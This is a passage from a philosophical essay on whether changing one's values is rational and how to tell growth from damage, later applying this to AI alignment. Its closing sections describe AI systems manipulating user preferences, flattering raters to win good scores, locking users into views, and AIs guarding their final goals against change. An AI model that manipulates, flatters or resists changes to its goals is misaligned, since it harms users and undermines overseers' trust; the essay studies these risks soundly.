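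If she gives her past, present and future selves weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, accepting scores 5.6 (0.9 + 1.5 + 3.2) and staying scores 5.8 (0.4 + 3.0 + 2.4), so she should stay. If she instead raises her past self's weight to 0.2 and lowers her present self's to 0.4, accepting scores 6.2 and staying scores 5.6, so she should accept.

The method can also allow for uncertainty about how she will change. If there is only a 60% chance that she would come to value the job at 8, and she would otherwise still value it at 3, the 8 in the table becomes 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3, or 6. With the second set of weights, accepting now scores 5.4, and she should stay after all.

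Small changes in the weights can therefore change the decision, and Ana can't derive the weights from facts about her preferences. Setting them means making value judgments about how loyal to be to her old ambitions and how far to defer to a person she hasn't yet become. Derek Parfit gives the example of a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and fears it will corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. He gives that later self no weight, and someone who thinks he should give it some disagrees with him about what matters, rather than about a calculation. Letting all of Ana's selves vote on the weights wouldn't avoid the problem, because she would still have to decide how much each vote counts.

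The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes two further objections to Paul. The first is that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves like other people whose interests she must balance, when the difficulty was how to see such a self as *herself*. The second is that the method assumes an 8 for one self means the same as an 8 for another. The von Neumann and Morgenstern theorem doesn't justify that assumption, because it allows the zero and unit of each scale to be chosen separately. If we doubled every number for Ana's later self as a partner, that self's ranking would stay the same, but accepting would score higher under both sets of weights. Pettigrew proposes a way to match the scales, and critics dispute whether it succeeds. Adaptive utility has a similar problem, though it is less obvious because only one of the possible sets of tastes is real. The calculation for jobs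 A and B still assumed that a 5 meant the same whether or not Ana turned out to like B.

How the later self came by her preferences may also matter. A weighted average counts her contentment equally whether she learned to see something good in the job or merely got used to it. The same issue arises with AI assistants, which Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero expect to shape their users' values (*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, 2026).

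### Goals as hypotheses

James March described rational choice as resting on two guesses, one about consequences and one about future preferences. He suggested that people who can't make the second guess with any confidence treat their goals as hypotheses. They can act for a while as if they had a different goal and see whether they come to believe in it. March thought that people and organisations needed some room for this kind of play, in which they do things before they have a good reason to do them. Ana might spend a month behaving as if clients mattered more to her than anything else, without first deciding that they do.

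This resembles the one-year trial of job B, and also Dewey's practice of testing value judgments by acting on them. But to calculate that the trial was worth 67, Ana had to know in advance that she would either like the job or get nothing from it, and put a number on each outcome. Someone following March's advice needs no such list. Halfway through the month, Ana might discover that she cares little about clients or status and a great deal about training the junior staff, which she had not thought to consider. She can adopt that as her next hypothesis, whereas in a model that gave it zero probability at the start, the probability would stay at zero whatever the evidence. However, March's advice gives her no way to calculate whether the month is worthwhile or when to stop.

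The calculations are therefore most useful for the part of Ana's uncertainty that resembles ordinary ignorance. They give her good reasons to try the work before committing herself and to bargain for a way back, even if she expects to dislike it. But they assume she already knows what counts as a good result. Her 10 for job B records how much she would value it, and a more accurate number won't help if she is unsure whether prestige deserves to be valued. With the two jobs, she could calculate that full knowledge of her tastes was worth 70 and that the trial fell only 3 short. If becoming a partner would change her preferences, she can't calculate a similar figure until she has decided which set of preferences to use.

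## Whether changing one's values is part of being a reasoning agent

Decision theory stopped helping Ana at the point where the partnership might change what she cares about. The theory treats such a change as something that happens to her, which she can plan around as she would plan around bad weather. Defenders of the development view think that changing one's values can be part of reasoning itself. They might be making any of three claims:

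- People do in fact revise their values.
- Agents with limited minds, in a world that keeps surprising them, need to revise their values.
- Nothing counts as a reasoning agent unless it can revise its values.

Each claim on the list is stronger than the one before it. People could revise their values without needing to. And human beings might need to revise theirs even if some other creature could reason well with the same values all its life.

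### Whether people's values really change

Ana's values could change in several ways. She might give up a value, such as caring what her parents think of her career. She might come to care about training junior staff without caring any less about anything else. Or she might refine a value. If she has always thought honesty meant not saying anything false, she may come to think it also forbids misleading a client with true figures.

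A sceptic can say that such changes leave our underlying values the same. Someone who stops walking to a bakery because it has closed likes bread as much as ever. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) considers a similar reading of Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. We might naturally say that Scrooge used to want to hoard money and came to want to spread good cheer, but we could also say that he always wanted to be happy and was wrong about how.

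The explanation in terms of bread is good because it leads us to expect that she will look for another bakery. Saying that Scrooge wanted to be happy leads us to expect nothing in particular, since it would have worked just as well if he had taken up the violin or doubled his tenants' rents. Millgram made a similar complaint about "dummy goals". Describing people this way also has a practical disadvantage. A friend who loves poetry can make someone want to read a poem by explaining what is good about it, but she will probably have less success if she calls poetry an effective source of pleasure.

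The sceptic might say instead that the new values were there all along and have only unfolded. A child who hates all violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or she may decide that only a strong state can stop people from hurting one another, and support its police and army. If her experiences determine which of these happens, her childhood hatred of violence did not already contain the view she came to hold. The sceptic may insist that something else hidden in the child did. Nobody can rule this out, but it explains nothing unless he can say in advance what the hidden value is.

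He could also say, surely correctly, that she already had a disposition to become a pacifist under some conditions and a supporter of the army under others. But it is strange to call that disposition a value, just as it would be strange to say that a baby already speaks French because she would speak it if she grew up in Lyon.

A person's values really change only if different experiences could have led her to stand by different things, without either result being a mistake about what she already cared about. Ana may find out that she loves sailing only because a friend owns a boat, but if she had the taste for it all along, her values haven't changed. The experiments with switched photographs are fairly good evidence that mild preferences do change in this way, because it is hard to believe that people had a hidden liking for whichever face the experimenter handed them. Callard's music student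 and Paul's new parents are more important examples, but less conclusive.

It is hard to deny that people revise their values. Someone who thinks uncertainty about our values is a defect can accept this, because many defects are common.

### Meeting something one has no view about

A recent argument that limited agents *need* to revise their values starts from the fact that nobody is born with a complete picture of the world. It has five steps:

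1. A limited agent does not start out with concepts for everything it might meet.
2. So it will sometimes meet something that its concepts did not cover.
3. It cannot already have an attitude to something it had no way of thinking about.
4. It has to form an attitude in order to act.
5. Forming a new attitude of this kind changes its values.

Reliable contraception, for example, raised questions about sex, marriage and the position of women that few people had needed to answer before, and artificial wombs would do the same for parenthood.

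People can, however, have an attitude to something they have never thought of. Someone who hates pain has no idea what dental instruments will look like in 2090, but she is already against any that hurt. When she encounters one, she will apply a value she already has, so her values won't have changed. A defender of hidden values can make this point without claiming that a child already has an opinion on everything she will ever encounter.

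But general values don't always give an answer. Suppose a woman has always wanted to be a mother. Carrying a child, being related to it and bringing it up usually go together, so she has never asked which of these she wants. If she could use an artificial womb, she would have to ask, and her wish to be a mother, as it stands, may not favour one answer over another. If it doesn't, she will have to refine it. The argument needs only the weaker premise that an agent's existing values sometimes leave open what to think of something new.

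Whether a reasoning agent changes its values depends on the agent and its surroundings. AlphaZero, a chess program that Petersen discusses, learned by playing that its queen is worth more than its knights, but it will still sacrifice the queen if that wins the game. Winning is a definite goal and the rules of chess don't change, so AlphaZero never has to decide what else to value. An agent outside chess might also have a goal precise enough to cover every case. People don't, and their surroundings keep changing because other people invent things.

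People can also decline to form a view. Someone could live happily without an opinion on artificial wombs. But Ana cannot stay neutral about the partnership, because if she says nothing for two weeks, she will have refused it.

### When old aims stop working

Millgram (2009) makes a similar argument in *Practical reasoning for serial hyperspecializers*, using a comparison from biology. Some species spread from one habitat to another, while others are highly adapted to a single one. Millgram thinks human beings do both, because they adapt by changing their goals and priorities rather than their bodies.

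Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, contrasts people with an imaginary creature called Piltdown Man. A Piltdown Man finds out early in life what sort of place he lives in, adopts goals to suit it, and keeps them until he dies. He fishes if he lives by the sea and herds yaks if he lives in the mountains. Instrumentalism would be a good theory of how he reasons, since he only has to work out how to achieve the goals he started with. But if disease kills all the yaks, he can't decide to become a merchant.

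He gets into trouble only because his circumstances change. If the yaks in his valley stay healthy, he may do as well as any of us and worry less. The comparison supports the claim that agents need to revise their values only where circumstances are likely to change a lot within a lifetime.

In his book on practical induction, his name for learning from experience what is worth pursuing, Millgram also argues that people need this kind of learning to be unified agents. Buckareff considers this the strongest point in the theory's favor. When Ana asks what she should do, she assumes that there is one agent who could act on the answer. If her ambition led her to sign the contract and her love of free evenings led her to tear it up, and she had no way to bring the two together, there would be no point in asking. So she has to be unified enough to reconcile such conflicts.

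To do that, she needs judgments about how her concerns compare. She may have learned, for instance, to miss choir for a client's emergency but not for a client's impatience. But new situations can make old judgments obsolete. As a partner, she might have to decide whether to dismiss a friend whose mistakes are costing the firm money, and nothing she learned as an employee may help her weigh loyalty against forty other people's jobs. Millgram argues that only experience, including what other people tell her about theirs, can supply the judgments she lacks. If she couldn't learn this way, she could no longer act as one agent once her circumstances had changed enough.

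The weakest part of this argument is the claim that *only* experience will do. Ana might instead make her ends more definite until they fit together, as Richardson recommends, or commit herself in the way Chang describes. Millgram has shown at most that she needs some means of forming new judgments about what matters, and needing a method does not make it reliable. Millgram himself concludes only that someone who is deliberating is within her rights to rely on practical induction, because deliberating would otherwise make no sense.

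The argument also doesn't apply to an agent with a single concern, because such an agent has nothing to reconcile. Nor does it clearly show that Ana must stay unified over time. Buckareff reports that Millgram considers a person's unity over the years more open to doubt than her unity at one moment. Ana might need to unify her concerns to answer the firm this month without needing to be the same agent, in any deep sense, in ten years.

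### Protecting the goals one has

An agent that could revise its values may still have good reason not to, since most changes would be a loss by its current values. A robot that cares only about planting oaks will avoid concerts if they could lead it to love music and spend less time planting. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued on similar grounds that very capable AI systems would tend to protect their final goals.

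This is a good argument when there is a definite goal to protect. But suppose the robot's goal is to restore a wood, and the goal doesn't specify whether a wood full of pines would count. The robot can't protect its goal by refusing to decide, because it has to plant something. Either decision makes the goal more definite, and neither is a loss by the standard of the original goal. Ana is in both positions, because her love of choir on Tuesdays is definite enough for her to guard it against the firm, but her wish for a successful life is not.

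A similar disagreement comes up in the discussion of *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023), an essay by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. The essay describes how an agent can come to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Someone who objects to several different ways of harming nature may come to think of herself as an environmentalist. Utilitarians go much further and treat nearly all their moral intuitions as being about welfare. Ngo thinks agents trade simplicity against what he calls conservatism, which is keeping the values they already have. An agent that favors simplicity may give up values that mattered a great deal to it. For example, a person who once valued honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian and start lying whenever it is useful.

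One reader asked why any agent would replace its values with a simpler one that sums them up. An agent that cares about three things might use the simpler value as shorthand, but it would surely keep checking it against the original three. Ngo replies that the original values were never that definite. People who value both honesty and kindness may have no settled answer when the two conflict, and may not even be sure what counts as a lie. He points out that people before Darwin noticed that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings, but their idea of fitness was mixed with theology. Darwin's theory explained fitness and also changed what people meant by it.

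The reader answered that people do act when their values conflict, so one value must outweigh the other. But a person's choice shows only which value outweighed the other that time, not that a rule for such cases already existed. Another reader suggested the smaller repair of adding an exception for the case at hand, much as chess players refine their rules with experience. That seems right for much of ordinary life. Ngo himself observes that people rarely feel an urge to systematize their taste in food. So even if agents like us have to revise vague values, we don't have to reduce them to a few simple ones.

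Other people can also force someone to reconsider preferences she would have liked to keep. Suppose Ana would pay $100 to swap a village house for one in town, another $100 to swap that for one by the sea, and another $100 to swap that for the village house. After three swaps she is back where she started and $300 poorer. Millgram (2018), in *Are you Serious?*, suggests that discovering this kind of inconsistency is often useful because it makes people rethink their priorities. Decision theory requires Ana to give up at least one of the three preferences, but she has to decide which on some other basis.

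### Whether anyone can learn a final end

The robot judged every possible change by the final goal it already had. Petersen gives a more general argument, which seems to show that nothing could ever *learn* a final end. If a blow to the head leaves someone kinder, she has been lucky, but she hasn't learned anything. To learn, she has to compare how she is doing with how she should be doing. So to learn a final end, she would have to correct it by some further standard. But then meeting that standard was her real final end, and the one she corrected was only a means to it.

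Bostrom accepts something like this for machines. In an example that Petersen discusses, a machine has the goal of realising whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. It can learn more about what the envelope contains, but its goal stays the same. If people were like this machine, all their uncertainty about their final ends would be about hidden values.

Petersen is willing to count this as learning a final end, because a goal that started out mysterious becomes clear. But an envelope contains a definite text, and nobody has written down what happiness or a successful life consists of. Petersen, like Richardson, turns to specification for ends this vague, but he wants people's beliefs as well as their ends to fit together. Someone who wants grapes that are out of reach may look for a ladder or stop wanting them, depending on what else she wants and believes. Petersen compares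 this to planning the seating at a wedding, where no guest has a fixed place and moving one may please or annoy several others. An obvious danger is that people will adjust their goals to whatever is easy to get, which he calls "thinkful wishing".

Petersen more or less accepts the objection that coherence is then the real final end and never changes, but it seems better to call coherence a standard than an end. A person who gives up one of two contradictory beliefs is following a standard of consistency, not deriving the belief she keeps from a deeper belief about consistency. Similarly, Scrooge could come to value good cheer because it fits better with everything else he feels and believes, without having pursued coherence all his life.

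Petersen also tells the story of Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had to choose between staying at Columbia and moving to Harvard. When a colleague advised him to apply his own theory, he supposedly replied, "Come on, Ernest. This is serious." In fact, Raiffa and his wife did score the options on ten objectives. Petersen notes that the top option can depend on how much weight each objective gets, as it did with Ana's past and future selves.

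Petersen thinks people agonise over such choices because they believe one combination really is better for them. Petersen takes this as a sign of a richer value behind the separate objectives. The agonising is weak evidence, since people might agonise just as much if nothing settled the matter. But the Raiffas had a sensible way of checking their answer, which was to commit themselves in every way except formally and wait a week to see how they slept.

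Petersen's account therefore explains how people could learn final ends that start out vague, or that they hold alongside many others. It doesn't apply to an agent whose only end is perfectly definite. The robot could never learn that planting oaks was a mistake, because it has nothing else to judge by.

### Whether it can be a mistake to lack a desire

A follower of Hume could accept all this and still deny that reasoning can show anyone to lack a desire she ought to have. The philosopher Michael Smith has argued against this view for thirty years. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he held that people who reasoned perfectly would all reach the same basic desires about what matters morally. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, concedes that his argument for this failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers who each work to bring their beliefs and desires into harmony. One becomes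 a utilitarian, and the other comes to believe in duties that utilitarians reject. Each has considered the other's starting points and found satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. To show that one of them had reasoned badly, we would have to say whose starting points were credible, and Smith cannot see how to do that without assuming which desires are right.

Smith's new argument starts from what agents are, which is things that learn about the world and satisfy their desires in it. Smith thinks we can rank agents by how well they do this, just as we can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts. An ideal agent would do what she has most reason to do in any circumstances, and not just by luck. But other people could easily prevent this, and so could her earlier self. For example, Ana might sign a contract at 25 that she is desperate to escape at 35. Smith concludes that ideal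 agents would all want everyone to have the abilities that agents need, and would want not to interfere with anyone's use of those abilities, including their own future use. Anyone who lacks these two desires is open to criticism, whatever else she wants.

Smith does not claim to have shown that this is the best possible account of an ideal agent. It is also unclear whether reliability is a good test for a theory of what people have reason to do. If people only had reason to do easy things, they could do them very reliably, but that doesn't suggest that they have no reason to do harder things. Someone might also wonder why she should care about being a good specimen of her kind, since a parasite that is bad at living off its host is a poor parasite but isn't making a mistake about what to want.

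Even if Smith is right that reasoning can count against lacking certain desires, it doesn't follow that every agent must be able to change its desires. An agent that had both of the ideal desires from the start would never need to revise them. His argument has some bearing on protecting one's goals, since a person who made sure she could never act on her later desires would be interfering with her later self. But the robot that avoids concerts prevents the love of music from ever arising, so there is no later desire for it to frustrate.

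### Doubt and wholeheartedness

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that being *wholehearted*, or roughly, undivided about what one cares about, was important for a good life. Yao (2015), in *Boredom and the Divided Mind*, places him in a long tradition that prizes inner harmony. Philosophers in this tradition point out that wholehearted people act on their judgment more reliably and are spared much regret and inner struggle. On this view, Ana would be better off without her doubts.

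Frankfurt's ideal of wholeheartedness is compatible with being able to revise one's values. A doctor can believe wholeheartedly in a treatment and still abandon it when the trials go badly. Ana could likewise be wholehearted about accountancy for ten years and then about something else. Frankfurt's ideal is a problem for the development view only if defenders of that view also think the doubt between commitments is good in itself.

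The ideal may also rest on too simple a view of commitment. Philosophers have often held that really wanting something means having a stable policy about it. In his 2018 paper, Millgram objects that being in earnest takes different forms in different activities. A scientist in a settled field shows she is in earnest partly by following its routines, but a philosopher who only followed routines would not be doing philosophy in earnest.

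Yao argues that inner division can come with good qualities. She discusses people who know what would be best but find it boring, like someone who stays up watching an inane television show the night before an important meeting. Such people may be shallow or ungrateful, but she thinks that in some of them, being easily bored is inseparable from being lively, perceptive or intelligent. Her argument weakens the assumption that a divided mind is always worse, though it doesn't defend uncertainty about one's values, since these people have no doubt about what is best.

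Boredom might also help people notice when an end no longer matters to them. According to Yao, Frankfurt took boredom as a sign that a person doesn't find something valuable or important. Yao replies that people are often bored by things they know to be good. *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point* (Trudel, Risko and colleagues, 2025) describes boredom as wanting to engage the mind and failing to, and treats it as one signal among many that a person is not making good use of her mental resources. If checking accounts bores Ana, she may need harder accounts rather than a different career. Still, boredom could make her look for something new when nothing has gone wrong, whereas disappointment would do so only after a failure. That would be useful to an agent that sometimes has to change its ends, even though Ana can't tell from boredom alone whether she is tired of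 the end or only of the task.

### Whether an agent must be able to change

Piltdown Man is a counterexample to the claim that a reasoning agent must be able to revise its values. He works out where to find grass, how to get his yaks through the winter and what to charge for wool. He cannot ask whether herding yaks is worth a lifetime, but it would be odd to deny that he acts or reasons. The same goes for the robot that plants oaks.

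The claim becomes true by definition if one answers that neither of them is a full reasoning agent because a full agent can question its own ends. Walden describes a similar complaint against philosophers who try to derive rules of conduct from the nature of agency. These philosophers argue that nobody can opt out of being an agent, so everyone must do whatever agency requires. Critics reply that they use a very broad idea of agency when they say nobody can opt out, then a narrower one when they say agency requires something interesting.

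Walden himself thinks agency resembles art. He notes that Kant, Sartre and Millgram all describe human beings as lacking the kind of fixed way of life that squirrels have. Being able to choose a way of life would itself be part of the nature of human agency, so the lack of a fixed one doesn't show that agency has no nature. Walden proposes that what counts as agency, like what counts as art, is permanently open to dispute. Artists produce things that stretch the idea of art, audiences accept or resist them, and no definition can settle the dispute in advance. People who invent new ways of living stretch the idea of an agent in much the same way, but there are limits to what they can invent. Nobody can decide to live as a "Mayan Space Milkshake", because there is no such way for a person to be, and someone can be a French professor only if students and a university treat her as one.

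If Walden is right, nobody can establish by definition that agents must be able to revise their values. A woman who vowed at twenty to live by one rule for life, and made herself unable to reconsider it, could argue that hers was one way of being an agent. Walden also suggests that human agents can't avoid taking part in the continuing argument about how an agent may live, which nearly restores the strong claim. But he only sketches this idea, and he bases it on how people take up new ways of life, so it would not apply to Piltdown Man.

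Changing one's values is therefore not essential to being a reasoning agent. But people do revise their values, and agents need to be able to do so if their values leave some new cases open and their circumstances keep changing, as is true of nearly everyone.

Someone who holds the defect view can accept this too. People need to be able to repair leaking roofs, but that doesn't make leaks good. If the pill gave Ana a ranking that covered every situation she would ever face, she might never need to revise it, but the pill's maker would have to foresee all those situations. If the ranking covered only this year's choices and the pill left her unable to change her mind, she would be in the yak herder's position as soon as the firm changed. She would be better off keeping the ability to revise her values, unless most of her revisions would make them worse.

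## Telling growth in values from damage

Ana can't find out whether a revision would make her values worse just by consulting her current values, because what looks like a loss now may look like progress afterwards. Someone who thinks it is proper for people's values to change therefore needs another way to tell growth from damage. Otherwise, they will have to welcome any change.

### Sour grapes, step counts and a cult

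A fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster uses this fable to explain *adaptive preferences*, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster meant an adjustment that people make without noticing and that eases the discomfort of wanting what they can't have. Other writers use the term more broadly. If Ana's firm had never promoted a woman to partner, and she found herself thinking that she had never cared for management anyway, she might have an adaptive preference.

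Elster argued against the theory that we do right by people when we satisfy their desires. If preferences could adapt without limit, the theory would give us no guidance, because people would end up satisfied whatever we did. The fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour would surely have been better off with them. But some people adjust their desires openly and for good reasons. For example, a dancer who is too old for the stage might set out to love choreography instead, knowing what she is doing and why.

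A different kind of damage happens when a simple score replaces a richer concern. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a relative who toured Europe with two friends who wore step counters. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily totals. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship. By his definition, *value capture* happens when someone encounters in her surroundings a simplified version of her rich or still-developing values, and lets it dominate her decisions without adapting it to herself.

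People can use a score without being captured by it. Suppose Ana's firm sends her a monthly figure for the hours she has billed to clients. If she uses it to plan her time, and sometimes asks whether chasing it is making her work worse, she has not been captured. But she might keep saying that she values careful work while judging every month by the figure. Nguyen calls this *application capture*, because Ana describes her values as before but uses the score to decide whether she is living up to them.

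Capture can also happen before a person has settled values to lose. Nguyen draws on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder into American law schools. Before a magazine began ranking the schools, applicants had to choose between places with different missions, and many had to think about what they wanted from a legal career. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants just tried to get into the "best" school on the list, and so avoided both a period of uncertainty and the thinking that went with it.

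Nguyen objects that institutions design scores to be easy to count and compare across thousands of people, so the scores are unlikely to suit any one person very well. He doesn't object that these values come from outside, since most values do, or that people haven't consented, since they often buy step counters in order to be captured. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He began looking for elegant climbs instead, and came home happy. This is a small example of Millgram's practical induction, which a captured person has stopped doing. Nguyen allows that the loss may sometimes be worth the extra motivation.

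A third kind of damage is *manipulation*, in which somebody changes a person's values by exploiting her weaknesses instead of giving her something to consider. Suppose Elsa has no interest in jazz until she joins a cult that worships it, and the cult uses drugs and psychological pressure to make her adore jazz too.

### Trying out the tests

Elsa's case comes from the researcher Nora Ammann, who argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that changes in values can be legitimate or illegitimate. She takes the idea of legitimacy from political philosophy, where a government can be legitimate because of how it came to power, whatever people think of its policies. She contrasts Elsa with Daniel, who fell asleep at a jazz concert but suspected that he was missing something. He spent several weeks listening attentively and came to love jazz. Both end up with the same new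 value, so the difference between them must lie in how they acquired it. Ammann suggests that legitimacy depends on how far the person directed the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

Ammann also describes Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz after a few weeks of videos chosen by a recommendation system. Finley never set out to love jazz, and the company wanted to sell advertising, but closing an app is easier than leaving a cult. She thinks this change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and she offers her account as a starting point.

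Her proposal is one of several possible tests. The table applies four of them to Daniel and Elsa and to three harder cases.

| | Does the later self approve? | Could the person have stopped it? | Did it come through reasons? | Can the person still revise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel learns to love jazz | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A child learns from her parents to care about fairness | Yes | Hardly | Partly | Yes |
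| The cult makes Elsa love jazz | Yes | Not once it had hold of her | No | Hardly |
| The fox stops wanting grapes | Yes | No, because he didn't notice | No | Yes, if someone brings a ladder |
| A walker comes to live for her step count | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, but she rarely thinks to |

Everyone in the table approves afterwards, so approval can't separate the good changes from the bad ones. It is especially weak against manipulation, because a successful manipulator also produces the approval. A better test is whether the person would still approve if she knew how the change came about. Learning this might well reverse the fox's change. But a thorough cult would also teach Elsa to be grateful for its methods, and the experiment with randomly "chosen" faces suggests that people can keep a new preference after learning where it came from. Later regret is probably more informative than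 later approval, because few manipulators aim to produce it.

Asking whether the person could have resisted works well for Elsa, but badly for children, who can't choose how their parents bring them up, and for new parents who find they love their baby whether they meant to or not. By this test, the walker's values weren't damaged, because she could have taken off the step counter on any day of the year, but if Nguyen is right, she has still lost something.

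Many philosophers would tell growth from damage by looking at the reasons a person's values changed. Daniel came to love jazz because he began to hear what was in it, whereas the fox turned against the grapes because they were too high, which has no bearing on how they taste. Daniel's change seems close to what we mean by learning. But it is hard to know whether reasons caused a change. The Swedish participants could give reasons for answers that weren't theirs. A manipulator can also change someone's values by telling them only carefully chosen truths. And some good changes have little to do with reasons, such as the affection that grows in someone who has to look after an ailing neighbour every day.

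The last test is whether the person can still notice that things are going badly and change again. We can apply it without first deciding whether her new value is good, which is a great advantage when people disagree about that. The cult fails this test because it punishes doubt, and the test also explains what is worrying about the walker. But it is too lenient in the case of the fox, and it can also be too strict. A drinker who asks a clinic not to let her out for a month gives up her power to change course in order to regain it. Someone who has learned to hate cruelty may be unable to enjoy it again, but nobody would call that damage.

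None of these tests is sufficient, but they have different weaknesses, so a change that fails several of them deserves suspicion. People can also use them to design experiments. Suppose Ana becomes a partner and after three years no longer misses her choir. She could take Tuesdays off for a month and go back. If her old delight returns in the first week, she had probably adapted to losing the choir. If she enjoys the singing well enough but keeps thinking about the trainee she is mentoring, and can say what she now values in that work, it seems more likely that she has learned something.

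### Systems that change what people want

These questions are becoming practical because many AI systems try to satisfy people's preferences and can also alter them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. In the standard model, a learning system takes an action at each step, the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores the result. The system looks for the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total score. Carroll and colleagues add a person's state of mind, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world, and the reward function depends on θ, so the same event can score well under her current state of mind and badly under a later one.

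Let *r*(*t*, θ) be how much someone in state θ would value what happens at step *t*. Over *n* steps, her state goes from θ₀ to θₙ. A designer could have the system maximise the sum of *r*(*t*, θ₀), which measures every step by her initial preferences, or the sum of *r*(*t*, θₜ), which measures each step by her preferences at the time. The designer could also choose the sum of *r*(*t*, θₙ), which uses her final preferences for every step, including steps before she had them.

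In one of the paper's examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes the idea, and values the first showing at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further showing at 100. If the system leaves him alone, he goes back to how he was. Suppose that it chooses once a day for ten days, and that leaving him alone scores 0:

| Whose preferences count | Show him the material every day | Never show it |
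|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob's on each day | 800 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 1,000 | 0 |

A system that goes by Bob's preferences on each day will convert him, because one bad day leads to nine good ones. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change once and never change back. If the system can get a higher average score from the changed person than from the original one, the best policy over a long enough period is always to change her. They think recommendation systems that learn from clicks come closest to this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

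Judging by final preferences is worse, because it ignores Bob's original objection. Converting him would be worthwhile even if the system had only one day. This turns the test of later approval into a target. Alice, another character in the paper, asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more in the end than nagging her about vegetables, and she ends up eating fast food without guilt. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate a response after reading it. A chatbot can earn a good rating by being useful, but also by flattering the rater or hiding what would have annoyed her.

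Following initial preferences gives the right answer for Bob, but not if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. The system will then keep him one, and if he recovers by chance, it will draw him back. This is called *lock-in*. A therapy chatbot that learned what a troubled user wanted on the first day might similarly keep encouraging habits of thought that he was about to question. Following initial preferences also doesn't guarantee that the system will leave people as they are. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would be miserable as one. A system that follows his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there.

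The paper goes through several repairs:

- A system that looks only one step ahead can't plan a long campaign to change anyone, but it may still choose clickbait, which pleases people now and costs their trust later.
- A system could use the preferences a person would have developed without it. It would then give up any chance of helping her do better than that, and it would still make the poet miserable.
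- Designers could forbid the system to change people's preferences at all, but in most of the paper's examples this leaves it unable to do anything.
- Designers could pick out one set of preferences as the correct one, if they knew which it was.

Carroll and colleagues also propose that a system should act only in ways that every self the person could become would consider at least as good as the system doing nothing. This rule protects Bob, but only because it prevents the system from acting at all in his case. The rule would allow some influence where all the selves agree, such as teaching someone to read if none of the selves she could become would object.

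The scores alone can't show which objective is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. Suppose the system plays string quartets to Callard's music student. She dislikes the first one, loves the rest, and would lose her taste for them if they stopped. Her numbers could be identical to Bob's, yet many people would want the system to convert her and not him. The two cases differ in how the change happens and what the person comes to value, and the model records neither. Better information about people's preferences wouldn't help, because the model already assumes that the designer knows all of them and how they will change.

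### Limits on influence and fuller records of values

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that systems will influence what people want and propose to govern how they do it. A system would try to improve a person's well-being over time, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints:

- *Inner coherence*: it should not set her immediate wants, practical goals, sense of who she is and deeper values against one another.
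- *Reflective endorsement*: looking back at the end of the period, she should not wish things had gone differently.
- *Bounded influence*: there should be a limit on how far her preferences move from where they would otherwise have gone, and on how fast.
- *Epistemic integrity*: it should not make her factual mistakes worse where they affect what she wants.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

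Reflective endorsement again means that the later self approves of the change, but here it is only one of five requirements. A system that turned Bob into a contented conspiracy theorist would meet that requirement but break the rule about factual mistakes, and probably the limit on influence.

The fox is harder to protect. If he believes that the grapes are sour, he is making a factual mistake, and the system might correct it. If he has lost his appetite for them, he is coherent and content, and the limit on influence will tend to keep him that way. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge a version of this problem. They say that comparing what happens to a person with what would have happened without the system is a good way to limit manipulation, but not when her existing path reflects addiction or discrimination. For a teaching program, they suggest comparing its influence with a human tutor's. Choosing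 the comparison therefore means deciding how much influence is acceptable, which is much of what the limit was supposed to settle. Kanwal and Tran also leave the size of the limits open and say that their five constraints are one possible set.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that growth is hard to tell from damage partly because values are recorded as rankings. If Ana moves her career above her friendships, the new ranking will be the same whether she has found work she loves or has given in to pressure from her firm, so nobody could tell from it whether her values had grown or drifted. They recommend *thick models of value*, which would also represent what a value is about, why the person holds it and how it supports her other values. A new value could then count as an improvement if it corrects a mistake or omission in the old one, or if it makes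 sense of a conflict. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as ways of respecting people, and so understand when each should give way.

In early work by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, a language model interviewed people about questions such as how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some first said it should simply tell her not to, because of what the Bible says. When the interviewer asked what they would pay attention to in making the choice, they mentioned things like whether she could talk to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

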